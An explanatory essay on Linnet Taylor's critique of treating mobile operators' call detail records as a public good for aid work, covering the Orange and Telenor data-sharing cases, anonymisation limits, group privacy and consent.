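# Linnet Taylor's critique of big data as a public good

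## Phone records, aid agencies and Taylor's study

In *The ethics of big data as a public good: which public? Whose good?* (2016), the social scientist Linnet Taylor disputes a common argument in international aid that data held by private companies, especially the phone records of people in poorer countries, are a public good, and that the companies should therefore share them for humanitarian use. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can practically stop others from using. Taylor argues that many parties have conflicting rights, duties and claims in company data, and that calling the data a public good favours some parties over others.

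### What a phone company records

A mobile network operator, the company that runs a phone network, logs each call and text its customers make as a call detail record (CDR). According to *Challenges and opportunities in accessing mobile phone data for COVID-19 response* (2021), a CDR contains identifiers for the caller and receiver, the date and time, and the mast that carried the call or text. *Introduction to mobile phone data*, a guide from Flowminder, a non-profit that analyses such records for aid and development work, also lists the duration. CDRs do not include the words spoken or typed.

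Suppose that a market trader in a riverside town rings her brother on a Monday evening. The operator's log gains one line:

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Caller | SIM card 7F3A (a code in place of the number) |
| Receiver | SIM card 22C9 |
| Date and time | Monday, 18:42 |
| Duration | 3 minutes 10 seconds |
| Mast | Riverside 2 |

The operator needs this line to bill the trader and run its network. UN-CEBD's *Data Governance and Safeguards in MPD Initiatives*, part of a United Nations handbook on mobile phone data, points out that operators do not collect such records for analysis or policy, and that any later use is subject to legal and ethical constraints.

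One line is of little interest to an aid agency. But suppose the river floods on Tuesday, and on Thursday the same SIM card sends a text through a mast in the hills, 60 kilometres away. The trader has probably moved. If 2,000 SIM cards used the town's masts on Monday and 500 of them are using masts in the hills by Thursday, the agency can make a first estimate of where to send tents, perhaps weeks before a survey team could.

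Estimating the number of people from the number of SIM cards requires further assumptions. If the operator serves half of the town's phone users, and half of the residents have a phone, then 500 cards represent about 2,000 people, provided that residents with no phone, or with a rival network, fled at the same rate as everyone else. The figure for phone ownership also has to come from a survey, and such places lack surveys. The assumption of equal rates is least reliable for the very poor, who are the least likely to own a phone. Taylor returned to this weakness in an interview published as *Global Data Justice* (Taylor, Richterich and Abend, 2019), citing another scholar's remark that big data are about "users and markets" and miss the people outside them.

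### Why aid agencies wanted the records

In many low- and middle-income countries the census comes late, has gaps or does not happen at all, and the figures that exist may cover districts too large to help plan a clinic or a food delivery. Phones, however, had spread almost everywhere. In the 2019 interview Taylor dates this change to around 2005 and says it let researchers study people's movements and economic circumstances without visiting them. Taylor also notes that people in poorer places leave far fewer digital traces than people in rich ones, because their devices are simpler and their governments collect less. This was part of the appeal of call detail records, which even a basic handset that runs no apps produces.

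The three uses Taylor lists, modelling disease, mapping poverty and tracking mobility, all had precedents. Piotrowski, reporting on a UN study for the news site SciDev.Net, mentions work on people's movements after the Haiti earthquake and on the spread of malaria in Kenya. Researchers model disease by combining the flow of SIM cards between districts with case counts to estimate where infected travellers are likely to carry the illness next. *Challenges and Potential Opportunities of Mobile Phone Call Detail Records*, a review of health research by Jones, Daniels and colleagues, describes similar work on migration and disaster response.

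Poverty mapping is less direct, because call detail records don't include household income. Analysts typically survey a sample of phone users, look for patterns of phone use that go with wealth or poverty, and apply those patterns to everyone else on the network. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group's *Poverty Mapping* reports that such predictions have succeeded in some countries, using call activity either alone or with satellite data. In the interview, Taylor cautions that somebody has to check whether the guesses were right. An untested proxy for poverty supports much weaker claims and much more modest interventions than a tested one.

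### The call to share

By the time Taylor wrote, this work had several names. "Data for development", or D4D, covers the use of new digital data in aid and development work; the French operator Orange also gave the name to a series of research challenges that used its African subsidiaries' records. "Data philanthropy" is the donation of company data to non-profit users, often through a body such as the UN. UN Global Pulse, an innovation initiative, was a leading promoter of data philanthropy and also popularised the phrase "data commons". According to GSMA's *The State of Mobile Data for Social Good Report* (2017), it tried to build data-sharing partnerships between the public and private sectors and to spread useful methods across the UN. Other development and humanitarian organisations also adopted the language of the public good, arguing that company data could fill gaps in national statistics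 and guide help in an emergency.

The Ebola epidemic of 2014 made demand for phone records urgent. *The Economist* called for the release of West African call records to researchers, as Hill (2014) reported in *Researchers*. *Big Data for Good*, by CGAP, a body that works on financial services for the poor, compares the scramble for call records to a gold rush and reports that one operator in Sierra Leone received about five requests a week to analyse its data for the fight against the disease. It was unclear how much the records would have helped. Letouzé and Vinck (2015), who favoured developing the field, wrote during the epidemic in *The Law, Politics and Ethics of Cell Phone Data Analytics* that the benefits were "largely hypothetical".

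Taylor reports that the operators were generally reluctant to make data from low- and middle-income countries accessible through intermediaries, organisations that would stand between the company and the eventual users. They did not refuse all social uses of the data, however. Orange and the Norwegian operator Telenor both ran their own projects, on terms they helped set.

The reluctance did not end with Ebola. *Challenges and opportunities in accessing mobile phone data for COVID-19 response* describes "an uphill battle" for researchers who wanted phone data in developing countries during the pandemic, and lists regulatory restrictions, slow government clearances, negotiations over access, high costs and a shortage of skilled users. Some of these obstacles lie with governments and the users themselves, so corporate unwillingness does not explain every failed request. GSMA's *Mobile data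 for humanitarian action* (2026) finds that phone data have proved useful for tracking displacement, modelling disease and targeting assistance, especially when combined with other evidence. It also reports that humanitarian organisations often put broad access and speed first, while operators treat the data as a sensitive asset in a regulated market. GSMA is the operators' trade body and has an interest in making their caution look reasonable, but its description of the disagreement is close to the one Taylor gave a decade earlier.

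### The responsible data movement

What Taylor calls the "responsible data" movement was a loose network of agencies, researchers, firms and activists who met to work out ethical principles for sharing data. Much of its activity consisted of workshops. In January 2016, for instance, the non-profit the engine room and the International Human Rights Funders Group held one for thirty people from 26 grantmaking institutions. Responsible Data's *RDF IHRFG Follow-up*, the organisers' account of the day, defines responsible data as the full range of ethical questions that come with handling people's information, of which digital security is only one.

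Members of the movement were already asking some of the questions that Taylor would put to them. Responsible Data's *Report-back* summarises a closed roundtable on organisational policies, where participants wondered how to get beyond an organisation's wish to protect itself and think about "public goods and the agency of data subjects" (the people whom the data describe). They also worried about terminology, because a phrase like "data controller" has a precise meaning in European law, whereas ethical standards are more open to interpretation.

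Taylor judges that the movement was "not gaining traction" with the companies that held the most valuable data, particularly mobile operators. The participants in the January 2016 workshop, for example, were funders, who could set conditions on their own grants but had no call records to release.

### Taylor's research

Taylor came to the subject from development studies, with a doctorate from the Institute of Development Studies in Brighton and fieldwork in Ghana on the spread of digital technology. In the 2019 interview, she says that development scholars and surveillance scholars ignored each other's work. Development scholars were enthusiastic about data that could make poor people visible to those who might help them. Surveillance scholars warned that visibility gives power to whoever is watching, but they had mainly studied rich countries. Taylor accepts that people without a birth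 certificate or land title may badly need to be counted, but she still considers counting them through their phones to be surveillance.

From 2014 to 2016 Taylor held a Marie Curie fellowship, a European Union research grant, at the University of Amsterdam, for a project on ethical frameworks for big data in development policy. According to the project summary on CORDIS, the EU's database of the research it funds, its aims included distinguishing data for development as a movement from the ordinary use of data in development work, and mapping the people and organisations involved and how their objectives related to each other. The project had two main case studies. One, on IBM's attempt to optimise Bangalore's water system, went into a separate paper with a co-author. The other, on mobile operators, became the paper on public goods.

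That paper appeared in a themed issue of *Philosophical Transactions of the Royal Society A* on the ethical impact of data science. In the issue's introduction, *What is data ethics?*, Floridi and Taddeo (2016) aimed to outline data ethics as a new branch of ethics that would study moral problems in data, algorithms and the practices around them. Most of Taylor's material came from fieldwork.

Besides the case studies, Taylor relied on participant observation, in which the researcher joins in the activity under study. According to the CORDIS summary, she did this throughout the two-year project at international events linked to the International Data Responsibility Group, to learn what the people and organisations in the field wanted and which ethical problems they saw. She also mapped the network of people and organisations that took part in responsible data discussions between 2014 and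 2016. According to CORDIS, companies and activists were using the map to understand and influence the field.

A design like this is well suited to finding out how people justify their positions. In conversation at a conference, an operator's employee might explain why its lawyers worry about a request from the UN, which the company would not put in a press release. Two years of contact also gives a researcher time to notice when an organisation's stated principles follow from its incentives, which was one of the things Taylor set out to assess.

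The study is much weaker on how common any view was. People who attend events on responsible data are presumably more interested in the question than those who don't, and an operator that had decided never to share data had little reason to send anyone. A case study of mobile operators can also cover only a small part of the industry, in which GSMA alone represented nearly 800 operators in 2017. The most important group missing is probably the phone users themselves. A trader whose calls appear in a dataset was unlikely to be at a policy forum in Brussels, so observation at such events cannot establish what she would have wanted. Nor can time spent among professionals show whether shared records saved lives or did harm, which would require a study of particular interventions and their results.

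The network map has a similar limit. It can show who took part in the discussions, and so who was missing, but not whether the participants agreed or which of them had the most influence.

Taylor was also something of an insider. Data-Pop Alliance's *How to use Big Data* (2020) records a series of public events that the research group held with the Vodafone Institute, a think tank founded by a mobile operator. Taylor spoke at one of them in Brussels in January 2016, and she was also a Data-Pop Alliance affiliate. Her project gave feedback to European technology companies and had links with the campaign group Privacy International. Such closeness gives a researcher access and candid answers, but with some risk of adopting insiders' assumptions. The risk seems modest here, given how critical the resulting paper is of the language that many in the field had adopted.

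Taylor argues in the study that conflicting considerations lie behind any free sharing of company data, even for humanitarian purposes. Taylor also argues that talk of data as a public good favours some people over others and makes the data less likely to bring any social benefit. This last claim is the most awkward for the aid agencies, because they argue for sharing on the grounds that the data would do good.

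## Whether company data can be a public good

Robert Kirkpatrick, as director of UN Global Pulse, argued for sharing company data in an interview with Marie O'Reilly of the International Peace Institute, saying that "big data is a raw public good". He presented this as a middle position between European rules against reusing data without explicit permission and companies that considered privacy dead. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be prevented from using. A phone operator's call records meet only the first condition, because the operator can refuse access to them.

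### Two economic tests

Economists call a good rival if one person's use leaves less for others, and excludable if someone can in practice stop others from using it.

| | Excludable | Not excludable |
|---|---|---|
| **Rival** | Private good: an apple | Common-pool resource: a fishery |
| **Not rival** | Club good: a toll road | Public good: national defence |

Call records are not rival. A malaria researcher can copy a month of them to compute the flow of people between districts, and the original file stays complete. But the records are excludable, because the operator keeps them on its servers and nobody outside can use them without its agreement. Purtova and van Maanen (2022) reviewed the economic literature in *Thinking of data as an economic good* and found that economists generally classify data as a club good for this reason.

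A few scholars dispute the point about rivalry. Priscilla Regan argued in 2002 that personal information degrades with overuse, because people who resent secondary uses withdraw from the system. If a rumour spread in the riverside town that the army was reading phone records, traders might leave their phones at home, and the next month's records would give a less accurate picture of the town. Purtova and van Maanen reply that privacy or trust deteriorates in such cases, and that nobody has convincingly shown that the data themselves do. Their reply seems right for data already stored, but less certain for records that customers have yet to generate.

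Excludability depends partly on law. A government could order an operator to publish its records, so calling data a public good may be a proposal about how to treat them. The best economic support for the proposal comes from Joseph Stiglitz, who argued that it is "socially inefficient" to exclude people from knowledge even when it is possible to do so. Suppose one aid agency has already paid the $20,000 it costs an operator to prepare the records from the flood week. A second agency would gain $10,000 from a copy that costs almost nothing to make, so refusing it wastes nearly $10,000. But this calculation includes only the cost of copying, and a rival operator might use the same file to find the firm's busiest masts, or an armed group might use it to see which way the villagers fled.

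Findings can be a public good even when the records behind them are not. If the agency publishes a map of how many people left each district, anyone can use the map and nobody can withdraw it, even if not everyone has access to the operator's files.

### An economic term in a moral argument

In *Why Is Open Data A Public Good*, Tennison, then technical director of the Open Data Institute, responds to two common objections to calling open data a "public good". People tell her that it isn't really good because it can serve bad ends, or that it isn't really public because skilled users benefit most. She accepts both facts but thinks the objectors have misread a technical term. Public parks are still public goods even though people deal drugs in them and those who live nearby benefit more.

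Tennison's argument is about open data, which a publisher has released to everyone. She also wants to deal with misuse through laws and social norms rather than by restricting access, an approach that suits bus timetables much better than records of where people spend their evenings.

The aid organisations Taylor discusses had already mixed the economic and moral senses of "public good" when she asked "which public? Whose good?" in her subtitle. Without that context, her question could look like the mistake Tennison describes, since economists call lighthouses public goods even though they mostly benefit people with ships. Taylor reports that the organisations wanted company data treated as a public good "because of its value", but value is not one of the economic tests. A dose of vaccine is extremely valuable, yet it is both rival and excludable. The organisations were really making the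 moral argument that sharing the data would benefit a community, and the economic term made this sound more settled than it was.

The subtitle does rely on the ambiguity of "public good", but the organisations introduced that ambiguity, so it is fair to ask them which public and whose good they mean. The questions are a much weaker objection to an economist who claims only that data are non-rival.

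### Data as an ecosystem

Taylor's alternative draws on the legal scholar Nadezhda Purtova, who treats people, platforms and data as parts of one system. A more familiar view is that data pass from one customer to one firm, and the two settle what happens next by contract or consent. In Purtova's 2017 account, as summarised by Purtova and van Maanen, people are the core resource and the collected data are a benefit it yields, somewhat as a lake yields fish. Someone who studies only the data will miss the long-term effect of data processing on social values, which corresponds to damage to the lake.

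The record of the market trader's call on Monday evening involves many parties. It includes her brother, though he may use a different operator, and analysts may draw conclusions about her neighbours from her movements. The operator owes its customers confidentiality, the regulator has to enforce the law, and the aid agency wants to reach people who have lost their homes.

Taylor sets this picture of "often conflicting rights, duties and claims" against the utilitarian argument that the data's humanitarian value makes sharing imperative. A utilitarian could answer that a careful calculation already includes harm to the brother and to everyone else in the ecosystem. This works for harms that somebody can estimate, but it doesn't answer someone who thinks the brother has a right to confidentiality that an agency cannot override merely by helping more people.

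The ecosystem account is weaker on who should decide. Purtova's 2017 work did not propose solutions, and Purtova and van Maanen accept that groups assembled by an algorithm are too changeable and opaque to govern anything. For example, a data user could harm the group of people whose phones used Riverside 2 on Monday, but its members don't know they belong to it.

Purtova and van Maanen also criticise governing data by economic category. Economists devised the categories to work out how to supply enough of a good, such as through markets for apples or taxes for street lighting. Applying them to data therefore leads to recommendations for supplying more data. Someone who wants privacy or better health has to analyse those aims directly, and data may play only a small part. This counts against the aid organisations, since even a correct classification would not show that sharing records improves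 health. It also limits what their critics gain by relabelling the records a club good or a commons, because changing the label does not itself protect anyone.

### Orange and Telenor

Orange came closest to what the aid organisations wanted. It offered outside researchers data from 5 million customers in Côte d'Ivoire, covering December 2011 to April 2012. Teams submitted 263 proposals and produced some 80 reports. Jones and colleagues describe four datasets:

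- the number and duration of calls between each pair of masts, hour by hour, for the whole period;
- the movements of 50,000 randomly chosen people from mast to mast, for two weeks;
- individual movements for the whole period, with only the subprefecture, an administrative district, as the location;
- the calling networks of 5,000 randomly chosen people, in two-week blocks.

Orange limited the risk that people could be identified from the movement data. An analyst who knows where a minister was on a few days can look for the one trail that fits, then use it to follow the rest of the minister's movements. Longer and more precise trails make this easier, so Orange offered either precise locations for two weeks or rough locations for five months. Its Ivorian subsidiary anonymised the records before they went to the company's laboratory in Paris. Orange also blurred the positions of its masts,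 which Jones and colleagues say it did to protect its commercial interests.

Orange's *Telcos data for development* (2017) lists 12 months of de-identified records for the second round, in Senegal. The subsidiary Sonatel replaced customers' identities with codes in Dakar before the Paris laboratory anonymised the data further. An internal ethics group of senior managers, mostly from outside the project, reviewed applications. Orange added an external advisory panel, which considered the risks of publishing results, including civil unrest. Data Collaboratives' *Orange Telecom Data for Development Challenge* adds that government ministries and international experts helped choose the research themes. Orange had brought in several more of the parties in Purtova's ecosystem, though apparently not the subscribers.

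In both rounds, the records remained a club good rather than a public good in the economic sense. Orange gave more researchers access, but they had to apply, and the company could turn them away.

Telenor shared data with a much smaller group. It worked with researchers from Harvard's school of public health on a study of dengue fever in Pakistan, and its own employees processed the records on a backup server. Jones and colleagues report that no detailed data left the company's premises and that the researchers used totals for each tehsil, a Pakistani administrative unit. Data Collaboratives' *Telenor Big Data for Social Good* gives the number of subscribers as about 40 million, while some other accounts give 30 million. The researchers found that the movement data helped predict where and when dengue would spread. A Telenor research report, *Mobile phone data for public health* (2016), sets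 out "a conservative model of data sharing".

Orange's approach produced far more research. Of the 46 health studies that Jones and colleagues reviewed, 25 used data from Orange's two challenges. But the number of publications is a poor measure of benefit, and a competition encourages people to find questions that suit the data. Telenor started with a particular disease and used data from many more customers, but outsiders had less chance to check how the data was processed or to ask questions the company had not thought of.

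### Why operators hold back

Taylor argues that differing incentives lead organisations to adopt particular ethical positions. The more specific reasons below come from operators, their trade body and other observers.

Some obstacles to releasing company data are legal. During the Ebola epidemic, The Economist's *Ebola and big data* pointed out that regulators in each affected country would have to order operators to release their records, and that researchers would have to sign agreements on their use. DIAL (2018), a report on data for development, also describes legal frameworks as holding operators back. An operator also needs a state licence, so it has a strong reason to avoid a release that the government dislikes.

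Companies have commercial reasons both to share data and to withhold it. Mast positions and traffic are useful to competitors, and preparing data takes staff away from other work. Purtova and van Maanen draw a comparison with hospitals, which would bear the cost of sharing health records while others got the immediate benefit. But DIAL argues that commercial incentives can align with public service and that pooling demand for operators' data could open up a market. Orange's Nicolas de Cordes told Devex that "we cannot leave this potential on the table and do nothing".

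Operators also have reputations to protect. GSMA's *Big Demand for Big Data* defends a measured approach on the grounds that customers entrust operators with their data. *The Economist*, in a passage reproduced by The Living Library, accepted privacy as a legitimate worry but also called it an excuse. It considered institutional inertia the bigger problem, since the employees who understood the benefits tended to be young and to lack influence.

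Taylor's point about incentives is useful because operators use call records to understand and target their own customers, as Jones and colleagues note. A company that cites privacy only when the UN asks for data therefore deserves some suspicion. It may still be right about the risk, since people can re-identify anonymised location data. Aid organisations have incentives too, because they gain from access while the company bears much of the legal and commercial risk.

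### Sharing after 2016

Taylor's most contestable claim is that talking about data as a public good makes the data less likely to bring social benefit. If the effect were strong, sharing should have stayed rare while such talk continued. Yet sharing seems to have grown even though people kept talking that way. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, for example, published a roadmap on sharing mobile network data "for public good".

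By 2017, GSMA and UN Global Pulse had identified over 200 projects or studies that used mobile data for social purposes, according to The Communication Initiative. Many such projects were one-off, and their joint report was partly about why so few had grown. Meanwhile researchers were working on ways to use records without handing them over. De Montjoye, Gambs and colleagues distinguished four models of access:

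| Model | What the outside user receives |
|---|---|
| Limited release | A sampled or coarsened extract, as in Orange's challenges |
| Remote access | A connection to the operator's system, from which only totals may leave |
| Question and answer | The result of an approved query |
| Prepared indicators or synthetic data | Ready-made statistics, or artificial records with similar patterns |

The Open Algorithms project (OPAL) uses the question-and-answer model. Researchers run algorithms on data that stay behind the provider's firewall, as *Mobile Phone Metadata for Development* (2018) explains. An aid agency could ask how many SIM cards moved from the riverside town to the hills and receive the answer 500, without seeing the trader's record. The operator would still need to restrict the questions. If someone asked for the total at a mast, and then for the total without one customer, the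 difference would reveal whether that customer had been there.

OPAL doesn't make the records a public good either, since someone still controls which questions researchers may ask. But it removes much of the reason to demand the files. People from Orange, Telenor and UN Global Pulse also co-wrote the paper on access models, so UN Global Pulse was able to work with the two operators even though it was the leading promoter of the public-good language.

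COVID-19 led governments to start using call records. MIT GOV/LAB (2021) describes how a Sierra Leonean government directorate, the operator Africell and MIT researchers used them to find out whether a three-day lockdown and a travel ban had reduced movement. The Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data found that all the operators it interviewed were considering ways to share call records safely, though operators willing to be interviewed were probably more open to sharing than most.

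Institutional programmes followed, and the World Bank's *Putting Mobile Phone Data to Work for Policy* reports support for 24 country programmes, with a goal of 30. GSMA's May 2026 report moves the discussion from whether humanitarian organisations can use mobile data to what conditions make collaboration useful. Its case studies involve partners such as Telecel Ghana, the Ghana Statistical Service and Flowminder.

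This record counts against a strong version of Taylor's claim. It does suggest a weaker version, that demands for free sharing were unlikely to succeed, since the arrangements that spread generally left operators in control of the raw data. But that would be true whatever the aid organisations had called the data. *Timely data*, from the Global Partnership for Sustainable Development Data, lists shortages of skills, statistical offices with little experience of private companies, and confusion over costs and incentives, all of which could stall a project however it was described.

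None of this shows that the rhetoric caused the reluctance. Aid organisations may even have appealed to the public good because operators had already refused them. The evidence would be stronger if operators had turned down requests framed as a duty to the public but accepted similar requests framed as a partnership. Sierra Leone offers only a rough comparison. Researchers struggled to obtain call records there during Ebola, but Africell worked with them in the next epidemic. By then the government was asking too, which could explain the difference without any change in framing.

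## Who defines the benefit, who consents and who is accountable

The aid organisations' moral case for sharing does not depend on calling data a public good. No advocate seems to have set the case out in steps, but a reconstruction would run:

1. Phone records can help save lives.
2. Operators and researchers can keep the risks of using the records small.
3. Anyone who can prevent serious harm at small cost ought to do so.
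4. Therefore operators ought to share their records for humanitarian use.

Taylor describes the claim that sharing is imperative as utilitarian, but many people who are not utilitarians would accept the third premise, which resembles Peter Singer's argument that a passer-by should ruin their clothes to pull a drowning child from a pond. The argument has a gap, though, because an operator that shares call records puts most of the privacy risk on its customers, whereas Singer's passer-by ruins their own clothes.

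Taylor opens the 2016 paper with quotations from Robert Kirkpatrick of UN Global Pulse and Geoffrey Canright of Telenor Research. Kirkpatrick was confident about the first premise, saying in 2013 that it was now possible to build a "360-degree observatory on poverty". His middle position on privacy also assumes something like the second premise. Canright worked for an operator, Telenor, whose dengue study supports the first premise. But Telenor kept the detailed records in-house, so its practice did not go as far as the conclusion. An operator could accept all three premises and still argue that they require it only to help, which may not mean handing over any files.

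In *Enabling humanitarian use of mobile phone data*, de Montjoye, Kendall and Kerry propose special exceptions to privacy protections where data could serve a significant public good or avert serious harm. The ordinary rules would otherwise still apply, but someone would have to decide which uses qualify for an exception.

### Whose benefit

The use of phone records after the 2010 Haiti earthquake is good evidence that such data can help. According to the *Mobile Data for Development Primer* (2013), a team led by Sweden's Karolinska Institute obtained the positions of 1.9 million SIM cards from the country's largest operator, from 42 days before the earthquake to 158 days after. The earlier data matter because people leave a capital city all the time, and only a comparison with normal travel shows how many were fleeing.

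Data about where people went saves lives only if responders act on it. CrisisReady's *The Use of Human Mobility Data in Public Health Emergencies* (2022) reports that a seminar of researchers, lawyers, ethicists and responders was still identifying technical, regulatory and "translational" gaps that kept such data out of field response. An operator could share everything the agencies asked for and still save few lives if responders couldn't use the results.

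Someone also has to choose which problem the data will be used to solve. In her other 2016 paper on phone records, *No place to hide?*, Taylor drew on 60 interviews, ten of them with people directly connected to Orange's first research challenge. An Orange vice-president told her that the challenge had "a fuzzy objective" for development, and the academic who organised it wanted to do something "big and interesting". Two-thirds of the 74 papers at the resulting conference were about tracking movement. That may reflect what Ivorians needed, but it is also what one would expect if mathematicians, physicists and computer scientists received a large set of movement data and then looked for a use for it.

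Taylor said in her interview with Richterich and Abend that the operators and technology firms that entered development work through such projects also brought their own ideas about poverty. A firm that sells connections may blame poor transport on inefficient routes, while a resident might care more about the fare.

One of Taylor's interviewees, who ran a Dutch transport consultancy, was uneasy that he had built a transport model for Côte d'Ivoire from the Netherlands and presented it at a conference that no Ivorians attended. His model could still have been accurate, since an analyst can estimate the flow between two districts from a distance, and malaria researchers can find out where infections travel without having grown up in the area. Distance matters more when the same pattern has several possible causes. A sudden gathering in a remote area could be a pilgrimage or a flight from violence,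 and someone who knows the local calendar can tell which it is much faster than someone who has only the records.

Taylor argues that misreadings are likely to be worst in an emergency. Remote areas have few masts, and people who are fleeing can't easily charge their phones or buy credit. She writes that "people's visibility can be in inverse relation to their security". Suppose that of the 2,000 SIM cards in the flooded riverside town, 500 appear in the hills by Thursday, 1,200 are still active in the town and 300 have gone silent. An analyst who places each silent card at its last known mast will count 1,500 cards in the town. If 200 of the silent cards belong to people who walked into a forest without coverage, relief workers relying on the analyst's map will send no tents to the group that may need them most.

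A humanitarian can reply that a partial map is better than none, and that an agency can check it against reports from the ground. This fairly defends using phone records as one source among several. It gives less support to the idea that an operator does wrong by withholding them, because the harm that sharing would prevent is then harder to estimate. It is also partly predictable who will be missing from the records. *Towards a contextual and inclusive data studies*, an essay in Society and Space, describes poorer and marginalised groups' access to phones and the internet as "highly uneven and interrupted", so even people who own a phone may drop in and out of the records.

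### One map, two users

Suppose an infectious disease breaks out in an inland district, and call records show 3,000 SIM cards a week travelling from there to a town near the border. If each card stands for one traveller and one traveller in 500 is infected, health officials can expect about six infected arrivals a week. They open a clinic in the town and test people along the main road.

A border force that wants to stop undocumented migrants can use the same map. It only needs to know that 3,000 people are travelling along the road, not their names or the infection rate. If it puts a checkpoint there, people fleeing the outbreak, or a war, have to turn back or take a more dangerous route.

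Taylor uses the term "function creep" to describe how people gradually start using data for purposes other than the one that justified collecting or sharing them. She takes from the surveillance scholar David Lyon the idea that surveillance ranges from care to control, and that function creep moves it towards control. In the United States, for example, only emergency services could at first obtain phone locations, in cases of personal danger, but law enforcement later gained access. Because each step is small, it is hard to say when the use became unacceptable.

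Some proposals involve both care and control. Orange's second challenge, in Senegal, coincided with the Ebola epidemic, and some researchers wanted to use the records to model quarantine policy. The ethics committee judged that these proposals had significant potential for misuse. A quarantine may save many lives, but it works by stopping people from moving, and a government could use the same model to confine a rebellious district.

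Taylor bases the border case on what the data make possible and on precedents elsewhere. She gives no example of a government using donated records to stop migrants. She also acknowledges that governments could often already get location data from operators. Sharing data with an aid agency therefore adds little risk from a state that can already obtain the raw records and has the staff to analyse them. It adds more risk if the map reaches a foreign border agency, an armed group, or a ministry that had the records but lacked the skill to interpret them.

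Jones, Daniels and colleagues (2019), in *Toward an Ethically Founded Framework*, found no known privacy breaches connected with the data supplied for the health studies they reviewed. They also judged that studies based only on mast-level records should carry a low risk of exposing individuals or groups, provided researchers leave out extreme records and rare events. The risk rises to moderate or high if researchers combine the records with restricted data such as hospital files. But a count of breaches would not include a border force reading a published map, because that isn't a breach.

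The health team could reduce the danger by publishing the map three months late, merging districts so that individual roads disappear, or showing it only to the people running the clinic. The first two precautions would make the map much less useful during the outbreak, and Jones and colleagues report that overly strict safeguards have sometimes ruled out valuable analyses. This is a problem for the humanitarian argument because its first two premises are hard to satisfy together. Fresh, precise data are the most likely to save lives and also the most useful to someone who wants to find people. Restricting the audience avoids much of this conflict, but only if everyone with access can be trusted and can refuse a government that asks for a copy.

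Refusing to share data can also harm people. One of Taylor's interviewees, who worked on a project to share data for humanitarian purposes, argued that failing to analyse people's records could itself violate their rights if it kept them from emergency relief. Taylor takes this argument seriously and writes of a "right to be seen" alongside the right to be left alone. If a clinic opens in the wrong town because a mobile operator's lawyers blocked the sharing of its data, some people will die who would otherwise have lived, and their families will probably never know why. An operator that considers the risks of sharing but not the harm of refusing makes the same kind of mistake as an agency that counts only the lives saved.

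*Ethical Challenges of Big Data in Public Health* argues that the same data may call for different standards when used to improve public health than when used to sell advertising. This argument justifies giving the health team access that a marketer would not get. It also implies that the permission should end when the purpose changes, which requires someone to notice the change and have the power to act on it.

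### What subscribers agreed to

The market trader signed up with her operator to make calls. Operators can lawfully collect phone data without consent when the service requires it, according to an interview published by the Oxford Internet Institute. So she may not have agreed even to the collection of her records, let alone to their use in a study of cholera. If the contract does mention research, she usually has to accept it as written or go without a phone.

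*Public Views on Using Mobile Phone Call Detail Records in Health Research* (Jones, Daniels and colleagues, 2019) reports on a study in Wales, the only one of public opinion on the subject that its researchers knew of. They ran a pilot with 25 of their university colleagues, then held three workshops in 2017 with a total of 61 people. The participants were university staff and students, members of a panel that advises on data research, and adults studying health and social care at a college. Each group filled in a questionnaire, heard about examples of research and discussed them, then filled in a second questionnaire.

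| Finding | Participants (of 61) |
|---|---|
| Knew that researchers used such data for health | 2 |
| Had read their operator's terms and conditions | 0 |
| Content for health researchers to use their anonymous records, before discussion | 38 |
| Content after discussion | 49 |
| Wanted the terms and conditions to mention such research | 51 |
| Content for operators to share with academia | 36 |
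| Content for operators to share with government | 21 |
| Content for operators to share with charities | 16 |

The rise from 38 to 49 is encouraging for anyone who wants to share data. Thirteen people said they had changed their minds because they hadn't known about the beneficial uses. A few participants became less happy, including one who had not realised how much data operators collected. Participants worried most that someone would break their anonymity, that operators would sell the data, and that unknown third parties would use it.

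The last three rows are more awkward for humanitarian organisations. Just over a quarter of participants were content for operators to share data with charities, fewer than were content for them to share it with government. The questionnaire did not ask about a flood or an epidemic, and people might well have answered differently if it had. But their general support for health research clearly did not extend to every well-meaning recipient.

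The sample was small and younger than the British population, and each workshop lasted only an hour. Some participants were already interested in data research, and all lived in a country with enforceable data protection law. It would be unwise to infer that a trader in a country with an abusive army would also say yes. Even so, the study shows that asking people is feasible, and that their answers depend a good deal on who will receive the data and what they know about it.

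### Why anonymity is not enough

Operators and researchers often treat anonymisation as a substitute for consent. They reason that using someone's records cannot affect that person if nobody can tell whose records they are. Taylor describes an attack, proposed by the computer scientists Sharad and Danezis, that needs very little technical skill. In a small village, everyone knows who makes the most calls, so an attacker can pay that person for their call history. Matching the times of the calls to lines in the anonymised file reveals the codes that stand for the heavy caller and everybody they rang. If the codes stay the same throughout the file, one villager's sale lets the attacker follow the other calls, and perhaps the movements, of dozens of people.

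Better anonymisation, such as changing the codes every two weeks, would make this attack harder. But even perfect anonymisation can leave a group open to harm. Taylor cites work by the economist Joshua Blumenstock showing that a small survey of phone users, combined with a large anonymous dataset, can reveal patterns for whole groups by age, sex or occupation. In a civil war, an analyst might learn which phone masts serve a persecuted minority and when its members move together. A militia could then attack the road they use without identifying any individual.

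Individual consent offers little protection here. If the trader opts out, her neighbours' records still show the road, and she is as exposed as if she had agreed. She also could not consent on their behalf. The *D4D final report*, which summarises Taylor's research at Amsterdam, describes group privacy as a problem that arises particularly from interventions in developing countries that use new digital data. Data protection law has generally focused on whether a record identifies a person, so it is not well suited to this kind of harm.

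Vayena and Tasioulas (2016) draw a different lesson from the weakness of consent. *The Dynamics of Big Data and Human Rights*, published in the same themed issue as Taylor's paper, considers the right to privacy alongside a less familiar right to science. International human rights law recognises everyone's right to share in the benefits of scientific progress, and they argue that this includes a right to take part in research. Companies that control large scientific datasets may therefore have an obligation to let other researchers use them.

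Vayena and Tasioulas argue that people have an interest in controlling every use of their data, but that this interest creates a duty to provide such control only if doing so is possible and not too burdensome. When researchers think of new questions years after an operator collected the records, asking every subscriber each time may be impossible or too burdensome. Vayena and Tasioulas conclude that privacy rules should concentrate on how data is used rather than on its collection. In their view, research should have social value and share its benefits fairly, data users should avoid risky queries and be open about what they do, and the law should punish discrimination and compensate its victims. If such safeguards are in place and the research promises great benefits, they think there may be no duty to obtain a person's permission.

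This is a better argument for sharing than the claim that benefits outweigh harms. It explains why an operator might owe something to researchers, and it doesn't require anyone to override the trader's right to privacy, because it defines that right more narrowly. But Vayena and Tasioulas were writing mainly about health records, and their safeguards rely on courts that will hear a discrimination case and an authority that will make researchers comply. Where those are missing, removing the need for consent takes away a weak protection and leaves nothing in its place. Taylor similarly says that the alternative to consent requires both legal standards and the effective rule of law.

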